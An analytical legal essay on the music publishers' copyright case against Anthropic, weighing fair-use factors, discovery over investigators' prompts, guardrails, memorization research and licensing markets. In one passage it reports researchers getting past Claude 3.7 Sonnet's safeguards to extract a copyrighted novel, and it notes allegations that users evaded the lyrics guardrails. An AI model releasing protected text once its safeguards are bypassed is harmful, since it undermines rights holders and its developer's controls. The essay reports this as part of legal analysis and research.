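Claude can also alter a song by accident, for example by reproducing "Paper Lanterns" with half the lines wrong. The parties have argued over how to count these "hallucinated" lyrics. A faulty version that kept the chorus might still infringe, but one that shared only the title wouldn't, because copyright doesn't protect titles.

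When a user asks for a country song about a flooded farm, Claude can write one that copies no existing lyric. Anthropic regards such a song as the new content that makes training transformative, while the publishers regard it as a substitute for songs that people write. Both sides therefore want Lee to consider wholly new lyrics when she judges the training. If she excluded every output, the verbatim lyrics would no longer count against Anthropic, but it would also lose its best examples of new writing.

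### The tests on all 499 songs

The publishers' main evidence comes from their own investigation. They say Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for each of the 499 Works in Suit when asked directly. Claude often identified the song by name.

The publishers' linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, separately compared the outputs with the lyrics and found substantially verbatim overlap. The publishers call the resemblance "striking", a legal term for similarity so close that independent creation isn't a realistic explanation. Leonard's analysis may add little to a side-by-side comparison, because Claude is very unlikely to have produced whole lyrics by chance and Anthropic accepts that it trained Claude on them.

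The tests are strong evidence that Claude had retained the words of every song in the suit. They are weaker evidence of how Claude normally behaved, because the investigators may have failed many times before getting each lyric. If they got each one on the first try, almost anyone could have done the same, but if they needed fifty tries per song, Claude was usually refusing.

Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to find out which was true. In May, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order the publishers to hand over their prompts, but left Anthropic free to ask again. By December, she had ordered them to hand over all the prompts and outputs from the post-suit investigation, "negative as well as positive", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision magistrate judge allows deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025). The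 order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted for the investigators. She reasoned that the publishers were relying on the investigation, so Anthropic needed the full results to cross-examine their witnesses.

She also ordered the publishers to count their results. If they were supplying the numerator, she said, Anthropic was entitled to the denominator. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026) explains that the counts had to include lyrics, disputed outputs, and successful guardrail refusals. The disagreement over hallucinated lyrics did not justify withholding the counts.

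The number of failures may not matter for infringement itself. The publishers cite decisions holding that a defendant can infringe by giving a work to the owner's investigator. In one, *Universal City Studios v. TickBox TV* (2018), a federal judge in California accepted an investigator's repeated access to films through a streaming device as evidence that ordinary users had access too. People bought the TickBox device to watch films and television, so an investigator who streamed a film was using it much as a customer would. An investigator's success in getting lyrics from Claude is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because most of them don't use it to look up songs.

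### What ordinary users received

Anthropic's records are a better source on how ordinary users use Claude. In March 2025, Judge van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of prompts and outputs from before and after the suit. She barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample didn't represent the six months of records it came from.

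The parties then argued about the sample size. An expert for Anthropic proposed 1 million records and called requests for song lyrics "an exceptionally rare event" whose rate could easily be as low as 0.01 percent of user interactions. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers objected to an assumed rate of 0.006 percent, arguing that no single rate could cover the many kinds of prompts and outputs in dispute. After a hearing that May, van Keulen ordered a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs.

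At 0.006 percent, that sample would contain about 300 relevant pairs. A rate that low would help Anthropic argue that it didn't build Claude to supply lyrics. But Anthropic proposed the figure to choose a sample size, before anyone had counted the results. And because so many people use Claude, even a tiny share of its conversations could involve a large number of songs.

The parties also have a second set of about 15,000 pairs from the same six months. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) explains that Anthropic found these by searching for certain keywords near the titles or lyrics of the Works in Suit. This set helps show what Claude did when people mentioned these songs, but not how common such conversations were, because the search deliberately left out nearly everything else.

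Some of the 15,000 pairs may have come from the publishers' own agents rather than ordinary users. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the publishers had to disclose how many pairs their agents generated, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many triggered guardrails or otherwise failed. Lee needs these numbers before she can treat the set as a record of customer behavior.

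In August 2025, a judge refused to give the publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get copyrighted lyrics, according to Law360, so the publishers can't ask those users why they wanted them. The publishers also allege that Anthropic studied attempts to avoid its guardrails and found cases in which Claude reproduced their lyrics, according to an October 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the publishers can prove this, those cases would be better evidence of ordinary use than their own tests, because the requests came from people with no stake in the lawsuit.

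### Anthropic's records and Amodei's testimony

The publishers cite Anthropic's internal records as evidence that the company trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. Records from the time are often better evidence of a company's purpose than explanations it gives during a lawsuit, but an employee's message about what a model can do doesn't necessarily show why the company built it.

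In their dispute over sampling, the publishers cited one example from the records, saying an Anthropic founder had used Claude to search for their lyrics, "the very thing Anthropic denied designing Claude to do". This is good evidence that someone senior knew, or at least hoped, that Claude could supply lyrics. It is weaker evidence of why Anthropic trained on them, because a founder's use of Claude to find something doesn't show that Anthropic built it to replace other sources.

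The publishers also allege that Anthropic prepared its training data with an algorithm called Newspaper because it removed more copyright information than the alternatives did. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers' theory is that Anthropic wanted to keep Claude from showing that information when users prompted it for copyrighted material. If so, Anthropic must have expected Claude to reproduce some protected text. Lee found the allegation sufficient for the claim about copyright information to proceed, but she hadn't yet weighed any evidence for it. Anthropic may also have expected reproduction as an unwanted side effect and tried to hide it, which would look bad but wouldn't prove that reproduction was its goal.

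The publishers also rely on statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He has said publicly that everyone agrees models shouldn't output copyrighted content verbatim, and he testified that they shouldn't output it because "it's against the law to do so".

Lee doesn't have to accept Amodei's view of the law, but Amodei's testimony would make it awkward for Anthropic to defend reproducing lyrics verbatim as fair use. The testimony is much weaker evidence that training wasn't fair use, because Amodei said that models shouldn't reproduce copyrighted text, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it didn't train Claude for that purpose.

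### When the guardrails arrived

PayAuthors summarizes the publishers' claim that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. Both accounts could be partly right if the earlier guardrails did little to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics.

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup relied partly on Anthropic's output filters. That part of the ruling would help Anthropic less here if it released earlier versions of Claude without effective filters for lyrics.

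If Anthropic's expert is right that the current guardrails are "extremely effective", users are unlikely to get many lyrics from Claude now, which makes it easier to believe that Anthropic doesn't want them to. But the publishers are also suing over what earlier models did, and effective guardrails today are weak evidence of how those models behaved. Even when guardrails stop Claude from printing a song, they don't remove what it learned from the song in training.

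The publishers argue that Anthropic's delay in adding guardrails shows it could have prevented the copying but didn't, and that its ability to block lyrics shows it controls what Claude writes. The first argument may be limited by a federal evidence rule that generally bars a party from using the other side's later repairs to prove fault, because allowing such evidence could discourage repairs. A judge can still admit evidence of later repairs to prove control when the defendant denies having it, so the rule is less of an obstacle to the second argument, which concerns who causes the outputs.

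### Who causes an output

Courts have mostly applied the volitional conduct requirement to websites and recording services. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found that the real estate site Zillow wasn't directly liable for displaying photographs that outside sources had supplied. It was liable for photographs that its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable home design feature. The publishers quote the decision for the rule that a company acts with volition if it exercises control over the copying or selects the material.

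Claude falls between these two examples. Anthropic assembled the training data, but it says it collected lyrics along with almost everything else on the web. A user chooses the song. In response, the publishers cite *Atari Interactive v. Redbubble* (2021), in which a judge in Lee's district found that automated steps can be volitional if a company designed its software to perform them for its own financial benefit.

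*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) is more helpful to Anthropic. A cable company let customers record programs on its servers, and the Second Circuit held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy. A Claude user who asks for a famous song by name is in a similar position. But that user provides just the title, and Claude can supply the lyric only because Anthropic copied it earlier, whereas the cable company's system recorded whatever program was passing through it.

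Unrequested lyrics are harder for Anthropic to blame on users. Someone who asks for a poem and receives the chorus of a real song hasn't chosen that song and may not recognize it. Judge Lee could decide that users cause some outputs and Anthropic causes others.

### How much text models memorize

Anthropic says it didn't train Claude to repeat lyrics, and the way models learn makes this plausible. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Developers usually train a model on far more text than it can store, so it can't keep all of it word for word. In the paper's experiments, once a model reached this limit, it began to memorize less and generalize more.

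Models can still memorize particular works within that limit. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested models whose parameters anyone can download. Even the largest models hadn't memorized most of the books, so an average across all the books would have hidden the fact that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel.

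The 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which the book and news publishers cite in their brief, tested commercial models that have safeguards. After getting past the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers obtained nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. They got only about 4 percent of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The research makes the publishers' result for 499 songs easier to believe, because a lyric is much shorter than a novel and a popular one appears on many websites. But researchers who deliberately bypass safeguards are measuring what a model retains, not what people normally receive, and their results can't show whether a developer wanted the model to memorize anything. Memorization is therefore better evidence that Claude contains copies of lyrics than that Anthropic trained it to supply them.

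### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled on memorized lyrics in a case with very similar facts. GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced recognizable versions of their lyrics in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models didn't store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they prompted ChatGPT to write. The court rejected both arguments. It found the outputs too close to the lyrics for coincidence and concluded that the models' parameters contained the words. It held that this was itself a reproduction under German copyright law, even though the lyrics existed there only as numerical values. It also held that the outputs were a separate infringement, and that OpenAI was responsible for them because it had built the models and chosen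 the training data, while the users had only typed simple requests.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about users, and the Munich court answered it much as the music publishers do. The court also treated the text memorized in the finished model as a copy separate from the training data and the output. Alsup, by contrast, treated any copies inside Claude as part of a transformative use.

The two courts could reach different results because they applied different law. German law has specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defense. One of them, for text and data mining, lets people copy works to analyze them automatically. The Munich court thought this exception could cover copies a developer makes to prepare training data, but not lyrics that remain in the model. It didn't have to weigh how far OpenAI's purpose differed from the songwriters'.

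European judges also disagree about what a model contains. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator wasn't an infringing copy, because the model didn't store any of Getty's photographs. Neither decision binds Lee, and even if she found the Munich court's reasoning about storage persuasive, she would still have to decide whether keeping the lyrics in Claude was fair use under US law.

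## Creative works copied whole: the second and third factors

Lyrics are highly creative, and Anthropic copied all or nearly all of each one, so the second and third fair use factors appear to weigh against it. But Anthropic in *Bartz* and Meta in *Kadrey* had also copied creative works whole, and both still won fair use rulings on training.

### Why lyrics get strong protection

The second factor is the nature of the copied work. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that some works are closer than others to the core of copyright, and that copying those is harder to justify. Factual works are further from the core because nobody owns facts and the public benefits when information spreads. For example, anyone may repeat the date, venue and song list from a newspaper's report of a concert, because the newspaper owns only the wording. Lyrics are closer to the core because little more than a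 theme is left without the wording.

In *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that "song lyrics fall within the core of copyright protection" (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2008). According to Judge Smith's (2008) opinion for the court, Leadsinger, a karaoke company, had sued for a declaration that either its compulsory license for recorded songs or fair use allowed it to show the lyrics on a screen. It lost on both points.

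Loeb & Loeb's *Leadsinger Inc v BMG Music Publishing et al* (2008) reports that the appeals court called the case's posture unusual because the trial judge had rejected fair use on a motion to dismiss, before the parties had developed any evidence. The lack of evidence hardly matters for the second factor, since a lyric is equally creative whatever the defendant does with it. The Sixth Circuit also put musical compositions at the core of copyright in another karaoke case, *Zomba v. Panorama Records* (2007), according to the US Copyright Office's summary. Judge Lee has almost no room to decide the second factor in Anthropic's favor.

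### How little the second factor usually weighs

Anthropic's main answer is that this factor rarely matters. In its brief opposing a preliminary injunction, Anthropic (2024) said it had used the lyrics to teach its models language patterns, "not to appropriate the songs' creative elements". It cited the plagiarism detection case *iParadigms* and *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which a publisher had reproduced concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The Second Circuit gave the posters' creativity limited weight because the book used them as historical records.

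In *Bartz*, Anthropic (2025) went further and argued that the second factor favored it, because the authors had already published their books and its purpose was transformative. Publication helps a copier somewhat. Copying an unpublished song may take away the writer's choice of when to release it, which can't happen with a hit from the 1960s. But Judge Alsup counted the factor against Anthropic for every copy it had made.

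Judge Chhabria's treatment of the factor in *Kadrey* (N.D. Cal.) could hurt Anthropic more. Meta had argued that it wanted only the "functional elements" of the books, and relied on the intermediate copying cases *Sega* and *Connectix*. Chhabria answered that a language model learns from word choice, word order, grammar and syntax, which are how people express their ideas. He held that the two cases didn't apply because a language model needs well-written text, whereas Google's book search would work equally well on books full of gibberish.

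The same reasoning applies to lyrics. If Lee adopted it, it would weaken two of Anthropic's best precedents, but it wouldn't necessarily change the result. Chhabria still found Meta's training highly transformative, and wrote that the second factor didn't "mean much for the analysis as a whole".

Other courts have given the second factor little weight when they found a use transformative. The Ninth Circuit said in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* that the factor favored the photographer only slightly, and the search engine won. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court found it little help with parodies, which nearly always copy well-known creative works. In his *Order on Fair Use*, Alsup said it mainly helps a judge assess the other factors. In *Leadsinger*, for instance, the court considered the creativity of the lyrics together with a commercial use that displayed them in full. The second factor could matter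 to Lee if she finds the first one close, but it is unlikely to defeat a use that she considers highly transformative.

### Copying the whole song

The Ninth Circuit has said that copying an entire work weighs against fair use under the third factor, the amount used. In *Leadsinger*, it counted the display of complete lyrics against the karaoke company.

The Supreme Court held in *Campbell* that the amount copied has to be reasonable in relation to the purpose of the copying. A critic reviewing a song may need only two lines, while a search engine that identifies songs from half-remembered lines has to index every line.

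Anthropic cited two cases for this rule in its 2024 brief. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit let university libraries copy whole books to build a searchable database. *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020), which binds Lee, was a dispute over a school choir's use of pop songs. The Ninth Circuit said in that case that even "entire verbatim reproductions are justifiable" when the copy serves a different purpose.

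Anthropic also quoted Judge Bibas's 2023 opinion in *Ross* to argue that the scale of its copying was practically necessary. That opinion now gives Anthropic less support, because Bibas later ruled against Ross and the Third Circuit found that the company had taken more than it needed.

In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found that the third factor favored Meta because a whole book is more useful for training a model than half of one. The same argument applies to the lyrics Anthropic used. It explains why a developer that uses a song would copy all of it, but not why the developer should use that particular song.

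### What reaches the public

Alsup and Chhabria both gave a second reason for excusing complete copies. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit had said that the amount a defendant makes available to the public as a competing substitute matters more than the amount it copies. Since the authors in *Bartz* didn't allege that Claude had shown anyone their books, Alsup called the copying "especially reasonable". Chhabria doubted that the amount copied was relevant, because Llama wouldn't produce any meaningful part of the plaintiffs' books.

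This test can also count against a copier. Chhabria took his wording from *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), which quoted *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), and the copiers lost both cases. The Internet Archive had lent complete scanned books, so the public received everything it had copied.

The music publishers have much better evidence on this point than book authors did in earlier cases. A determined searcher could see as much as 16 percent of a book through Google's tool, but mostly in scattered snippets, and the Second Circuit warned that a coherent passage of that length would raise a very different question. The 50 or so words that Llama could reproduce in *Kadrey* were a trivial part of a novel but would be about a sixth of a 300-word lyric. Claude produced far more than that for the publishers' investigators.

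Anthropic can reply that its current guardrails let very little through and that few ordinary users asked for lyrics. It would have a harder time arguing that Lee should ignore the outputs when she applies the third factor to training. The test excuses complete copies because the public sees little of them. A judge can't know how much the public sees without looking at the model's outputs, so Anthropic can't rely on this test without accepting that the verbatim lyrics count.

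Without the test, Anthropic could still argue that copying whole works was reasonable for training. Alsup's word "especially" suggests he might have found the copying reasonable even if Claude had produced some infringing text, though he didn't have to decide that.

### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

PayAuthors summarizes Anthropic's claim that a general model required essentially all public web text. Lyrics are part of that text, so Anthropic argues that copying them was reasonably necessary even though it had no special interest in them.

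The publishers draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. According to PayAuthors, they say *Warhol* requires a justification for copying, and that a company with no particular need for their lyrics doesn't have one. In their March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers suggested that Anthropic could stop training on lyrics, "which it insists is not necessary to its business anyway".

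As with Ross and its headnotes, the lack of a specific need for the lyrics weakens Anthropic's defense most if Lee has already decided that Claude and the lyrics serve overlapping purposes.

Alsup considered the question under the third factor in *Bartz*, although he thought the purposes were very different. He wrote that fair use is weakest when the copier could have done without the work, and that such copying needs "a particularly compelling justification". He accepted that Anthropic could have used other books, or none, but found its explanation compelling. He reasoned that training required billions of words, so using very many works was reasonably necessary, and using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

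If the 499 lyrics average 300 words, they total about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. In a collection of 300 billion words, that is one word in two million. Even if each lyric appeared on a hundred websites, the songs would make up one word in 20,000, and Claude would almost certainly have been as capable without them.

The same is true of almost any other 150,000 words on the web, so the result depends largely on how many works a judge considers at once. If she considered each work separately, every owner would win, because the developer could always have done without that work. But the developer might well need all copyrighted text taken together, in which case every owner would lose. Considering all the works together, as Anthropic wants, would even excuse copying a page that the developer could have left out without any loss.

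The older cases on copying whole works don't resolve this, because those copiers needed each particular work to provide a service related to that work. A plagiarism detector, for example, can't recognize an essay it has never stored. *Connectix* helps Anthropic somewhat because the court allowed more copies than Connectix strictly needed, but Connectix was repeatedly copying one piece of software that it had to study. Alsup's reasoning extends these cases to works that are useful only in bulk, and no appeals court has decided whether that extension is right.

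### What Anthropic could have left out

A sensible way to decide between the two positions is to ask how hard it would have been to exclude the lyrics. A developer's need for bulk text is a good reason for copying a work it couldn't practically have found among hundreds of billions of words, but a much weaker reason for copying one it could easily have skipped.

The evidence in *Bartz* suggests that Anthropic had some control over what went into its training data. Its engineers chose different sets of books for different models, compared the results, and could delete a book or a whole category before training. But songs on the web may be harder to identify than those books. Anthropic had catalogs listing the titles and authors of most of the books, while a song may appear in a fan forum or a wedding blog without its title. Lee refused the preliminary injunction partly because the works were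 difficult to identify.

Lyrics sites should have been easier to exclude. The publishers license lyrics to Genius.com, for example, and Anthropic could presumably have excluded a list of such sites. This wouldn't have removed every copy of the lyrics, but it would have shown some effort to avoid text that Anthropic says it didn't particularly want. A filter that recognizes lyrics in Claude's answers might also help find them in a dataset, although searching so much text would be expensive.

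Anthropic told the court in 2024 that a preliminary injunction would disrupt its product development "at catastrophic cost". This could be consistent with its claim that lyrics were a negligible part of the data, because a song may contribute almost nothing to a model and still be expensive to find. The order would also have covered far more than the songs in the suit.

Lee would therefore need evidence about where the copies came from and what Anthropic would have lost by excluding them. Anthropic has the burden of proof and knows most about its own data, so any gaps in the evidence should count against it, as they did in *Bartz*.

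Anthropic also can't use all of Alsup's reasoning about why the copying was necessary. He relied on the volume of text that training requires, but he also gave weight to the benefit of training on especially good writing, which Anthropic had deliberately sought in books. Anthropic now says it didn't seek out lyrics, which helps it deny that it wanted Claude to supply songs but leaves volume as its main reason for copying them.

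Anthropic could instead claim that lyrics teach a model something that other text doesn't. That would better explain why the company needed to copy lyrics, but would also support the publishers' claim that it copied them for their expression, and perhaps so that Claude could write more lyrics.

The publishers have a similar difficulty, because they say both that Anthropic copied their lyrics so that Claude could supply them and that Anthropic had no particular need for them. They can reconcile these claims by arguing that Anthropic needed the lyrics only for a purpose that isn't fair, but they would then have to prove that purpose with evidence other than Anthropic's statement that it didn't need the songs.

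## Lost lyric traffic and lost licenses

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the copying on "the potential market for or value of" the original. In *Harper & Row*, the Supreme Court called it the most important of the four. The publishers say Anthropic's copying threatens the fees they earn from websites that display lyrics, people who adapt songs and AI companies that train on lyrics. They also object to competition from new AI-written lyrics, a separate theory on which the law is less settled.

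### Harm from Claude and harm from all chatbots

A court considers how the defendant's own copying affected the market and what would happen if similar copying became widespread. The Ninth Circuit stated the second test strongly in *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), where a website had used a photographer's pictures without a license. Concord Music Group and the other publishers quote the court's statement that an owner "need only show" that the use, if widespread, would hurt the potential market.

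Anthropic benefits if Judge Lee concentrates on Claude, because Claude is one of several popular chatbots and Anthropic's sampling expert thought requests for song lyrics were very rare. If she considers widespread copying instead, the publishers don't have to show that Claude caused any lost visits to lyrics sites, and they can ask her to imagine every chatbot and phone assistant reciting lyrics without a license.

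But Lee would first have to decide what "the same sort" of copying is. If it means releasing a model that recites songs on request, lyrics sites would soon have little to offer once the practice became widespread. If it means training on lyrics and then blocking them in the output, as Anthropic says it now does, the sites might be barely affected even if every AI company did the same. So the dispute over whether training and output are separate uses matters as much here as under the first factor. In its 2024 brief, Anthropic took the narrow view and argued that training on the lyrics harmed no market that the law recognizes.

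Since Anthropic has the burden of proof, a lack of evidence could count against it, as it did in the *Dr. Seuss* case against ComicMix, which produced no favorable evidence about the relevant markets.

### How publishers earn money from lyrics

Sites that show song lyrics often pay to do so, though readers rarely pay to look them up. According to their March motion, the publishers license lyrics to two large aggregators, LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense them to search engines such as Google and to sites such as Lyrics.com. The publishers also license lyrics to Genius.com, streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and social media platforms such as Facebook and YouTube.

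People use these services to find the words of a favorite song, identify a song from a line they remember, or read a translation. The publishers say Claude has supplied their lyrics in response to all three kinds of request.

Suppose someone hears half a chorus in a supermarket and types it into Claude, which names the song and prints the lyrics. That person no longer has a reason to open Genius, so the site loses a visit and perhaps some advertising revenue. If enough people do the same, Genius will want to pay the publishers less when its license comes up for renewal. Google can also keep people from visiting a lyrics site by showing the words above its search results. But unlike Anthropic, which had no license, Google has a sublicense, so the publishers can still earn something from it.

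Anthropic's point that anyone can read lyrics online for free doesn't help it much on market harm, because publishers can still earn a fee from a page that is free to read.

The law favors the publishers on this kind of harm. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court considered market harm likely when a commercial copy merely duplicates the original and replaces it. Judge Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that it would be "easier to conclude" that a model hurts the market for books if it can regurgitate them. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup said the fourth factor, market effect, weighs against fair use when the copies "displace demand" for the owner's copies, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He found that the training copies hadn't done this, but he had no infringing output to consider.

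What remains uncertain is how many people have used Claude in this way, and whether the publishers lost any money because of it.

### The evidence on lyric traffic

PayAuthors reports that Anthropic's September reply cites expert analysis finding that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics.

This is believable, given how rarely people seem to ask Claude for lyrics, but that rarity also means any loss could be too small to detect. The number of people looking up lyrics presumably rises and falls with new albums and tours, so if Claude had diverted one lookup in a thousand, probably nobody would notice the difference in the total. The analysis is therefore decent evidence that Claude did no serious damage, but it can't rule out a small loss. Interest in lyrics is also different from licensed use of them, since people could be more interested than ever while a growing share of them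 got the words from unlicensed chatbots.

The publishers can fall back on the widespread-use test, which they relied on in August, according to PayAuthors. A study of Claude's effect doesn't measure what would happen if every chatbot supplied lyrics. But Claude's competitors have been available for years, and some have more users. If chatbots in general were drawing readers away from lyrics sites, total interest in those sites should have fallen by now. Steady interest would be some evidence against widespread harm too. That inference fails if the other chatbots mostly refuse to print lyrics, because then nobody has yet seen the effect of unrestricted copying.

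The publishers had little evidence of actual loss when they asked for a preliminary injunction. In March 2025, Lee found no proof of lost deals or worse terms in existing licensing markets, according to Loeb & Loeb. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her criticism that the publishers' declarations called unlicensed use "damaging" in general terms, but that none explained how training Claude had been, or would be, "enormously damaging" to publishers or songwriters.

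The publishers now say that Claude's output denies them their customary fees, makes their songs less valuable to licensees and threatens their revenue from existing licensees. The most persuasive evidence would come from a licensee. If LyricFind or Genius had asked for a lower rate because its users were turning to chatbots, Lee would have a specific loss to consider. The publishers may be able to win without such evidence, since Anthropic has the burden of proof and the test includes potential harm. But their claim that widespread copying would have "catastrophic effects" on lyric licensing would still be mostly a prediction.

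### What Universal told its investors

Anthropic also relies on a statement by Universal, the parent of most of the plaintiffs. According to Complete Music Update, Anthropic's April motion quotes Universal as seeing "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. PayAuthors reports that in September Anthropic said more broadly that Universal had publicly denied that generative AI was competitively harming music publishing. Anthropic was presumably referring to the same statement.

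Investors were worried that AI-generated songs would take a share of streaming royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026). On Universal's earnings call on March 5, 2026, its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, said people were uploading 60,000 AI tracks a day but hardly anyone listened to them. He estimated that they made up less than half of 1 percent of genuine listening. He added that Universal's contracts with streaming platforms exclude purely AI-generated tracks when the platforms calculate its artists' royalties.

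Nash repeated the point on April 29, after Universal's share of the recorded music market had slipped. Ingham reports in *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the 'leakage' causing analyst discomfort* that Nash blamed a light release schedule, not AI. Nash noted that Universal had reached its highest market share since 2013 the previous year, when many AI tracks were released.

Nash's remarks are good evidence about the streaming of AI songs. He told investors that saturation had already arrived and they didn't have to theorize about it, so he was describing current conditions rather than making a prediction. It is awkward for Universal to tell investors that AI songs aren't hurting its revenue while telling a judge that they seriously harm its market.

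But Nash's April comments were about recordings, and this lawsuit is about publishing rights. A person who asks Claude for the words to a Rolling Stones song doesn't stream an AI track, so Nash's figures wouldn't include the visit Genius lost. He also credited Universal's contracts for some of its protection, and a smaller publisher might lack the bargaining power to get the same terms. Concord and ABKCO didn't make the statement, so it is weaker evidence against them. Anthropic can fairly use Nash's remarks against the dilution theory, but they don't support its broader September claim about music publishing.

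### Remixes, sheet music and greeting cards

The fourth factor also covers the market for derivative works. The publishers license their lyrics for samples, remixes and interpolations, in which a new song reuses part of an old one. They also license lyrics for sheet music, karaoke, books, magazines, greeting cards and merchandise. They say Claude mixes their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways, and that this market would shrink or disappear if everyone could get such adaptations for free.

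The publishers rely again on *McGucken*, where the Ninth Circuit said that an infringing use would destroy a derivative market if it was of the same type as licensed users' works. They have a real market of this kind, and altered lyrics that keep a song's chorus may well fall within it.

Claude is a poor substitute for some of these products, though. A producer who wants to sample a record needs the sound, and a pianist who buys sheet music needs the notes. Claude could more plausibly replace a greeting card license, because a card company might want only a few lines of text. But the company would still need the publisher's permission to print a famous chorus, whether it got the words from Genius or Claude, so using Claude wouldn't save a well-run business the license fee.

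The publishers have a better argument about people who don't realize they are copying. If a card company asked Claude for a verse and Claude put a real chorus into it, the company might print it without knowing that anyone owned it, and the publisher would lose a fee it could have collected. Claude could also replace licensed products in private use, for example when someone has it adapt a song for a retirement party instead of buying a songbook. Each fee would be small, so the size of the harm would depend on how often this happened.

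The publishers also complain that Claude's adaptations could damage the reputation of their songs. Copyright owners often turn down uses that would embarrass a songwriter, but they can't refuse when a chatbot writes the adaptation. Lee acknowledged in 2025 that artists value control over their work, but added that all infringement involves some loss of control. A judge could accept that the publishers have lost some control and still want evidence that buyers would pay less for the songs.

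### The market for training licenses

The publishers' largest licensing claim is that Anthropic should have paid to train on their lyrics, regardless of what Claude wrote. They say its refusal threatens a market that is still developing. Copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, according to the March motion, and the publishers themselves have licensed songs for training to several companies, including Udio and Klay Vision.

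The Recording Industry Association of America and other music groups list more deals in their March brief. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) adds Warner's agreement with Suno and describes Warner's AI deals as of September.

| AI or data company | Music companies | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Kobalt | August 2025 |
| Musixmatch | The publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner | October 2025 |
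| Udio | Universal, Warner and Merlin | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Stability AI | Universal and Warner | October and November 2025 |
| Klay Vision | Universal, Sony and Warner | November 2025 |
| Suno | Warner | 2025 |

Some of these deals were already producing revenue by late 2026. Warner's chief executive said the company's artists and songwriters would share in what Suno earned from its more than 2 million paying subscribers. Suno agreed in its settlement with Warner to shut down its original model and build a new one on fully licensed music. Universal has also announced AI partnerships with Splice, a music-making platform, and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies described those partnerships as collaborations on new tools and ways to explore music, not just as training licenses.

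The deals make it hard to argue that there is no market for licensing music as training data. They are weaker evidence of a market for what Anthropic did, because nearly all of the licensees make or plan to make music. A company that generates songs needs melodies and recordings as well as lyrics, and it may be paying mainly for the melodies and recordings. None of the companies in the table is known mainly for a general-purpose chatbot.

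The Musixmatch deals are a closer comparison because they cover lyrics. The music groups quote a promise that the deals will pay songwriters in an "AI-powered world", but they don't specify in their brief whether the licenses allow anyone to train a generative model on the lyrics. A license to analyze lyrics or recommend songs would differ from the training license Anthropic allegedly should have bought.

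Outside music, OpenAI has made agreements with the Associated Press, Vox Media, *Time* and *The Atlantic*, and Amazon has licensed articles from *The New York Times*. These deals are better evidence that developers of language models will pay for text. But a news license can also let a chatbot quote or summarize new articles, so its price may partly reflect that use rather than training. The music groups also cite an estimate that the market for AI training datasets was worth about $3.6 billion in 2025, but that figure is too general to show what anyone would pay for lyrics.

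Some of the music licenses, such as Warner's with Suno and Udio, also came out of settlements. A company being sued pays partly to avoid the risk of losing, so its payment doesn't prove that the law required a license.

Still, the publishers may not need many examples. They cite *VHT v. Zillow*, in which the Ninth Circuit found that licenses for a "handful" of photographs showed a market that was more than hypothetical. If Lee has to decide only whether a market for training licenses exists or is likely to develop, the publishers have a good case.

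### The circularity objection

According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues that the publishers can't claim the licensing market at all, because a lost fee counts as harm only if the copier owed it.

For example, suppose a newspaper quotes four lines of a song in a review, and the publisher says it would have charged $200 for permission. If the review is fair use, the newspaper didn't owe the $200. A court that counted the lost $200 as market harm, and then used that harm to decide the review wasn't fair, would be assuming the newspaper needed permission, which is the question it has to decide. Every copyright owner could make the same argument about every unlicensed use, so the fourth factor would always favor the owner.

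Chhabria accepted this objection in *Kadrey*. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he refused to count lost training fees because the alleged harm came from the very use the authors were challenging. He drew on *Tresóna*, the Ninth Circuit's school choir decision, which binds Lee. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that a market for training licenses could develop, but held that the Copyright Act didn't entitle authors to exploit it. The two judges' agreement on licensing is more persuasive because they disagreed about competition from AI-written books.

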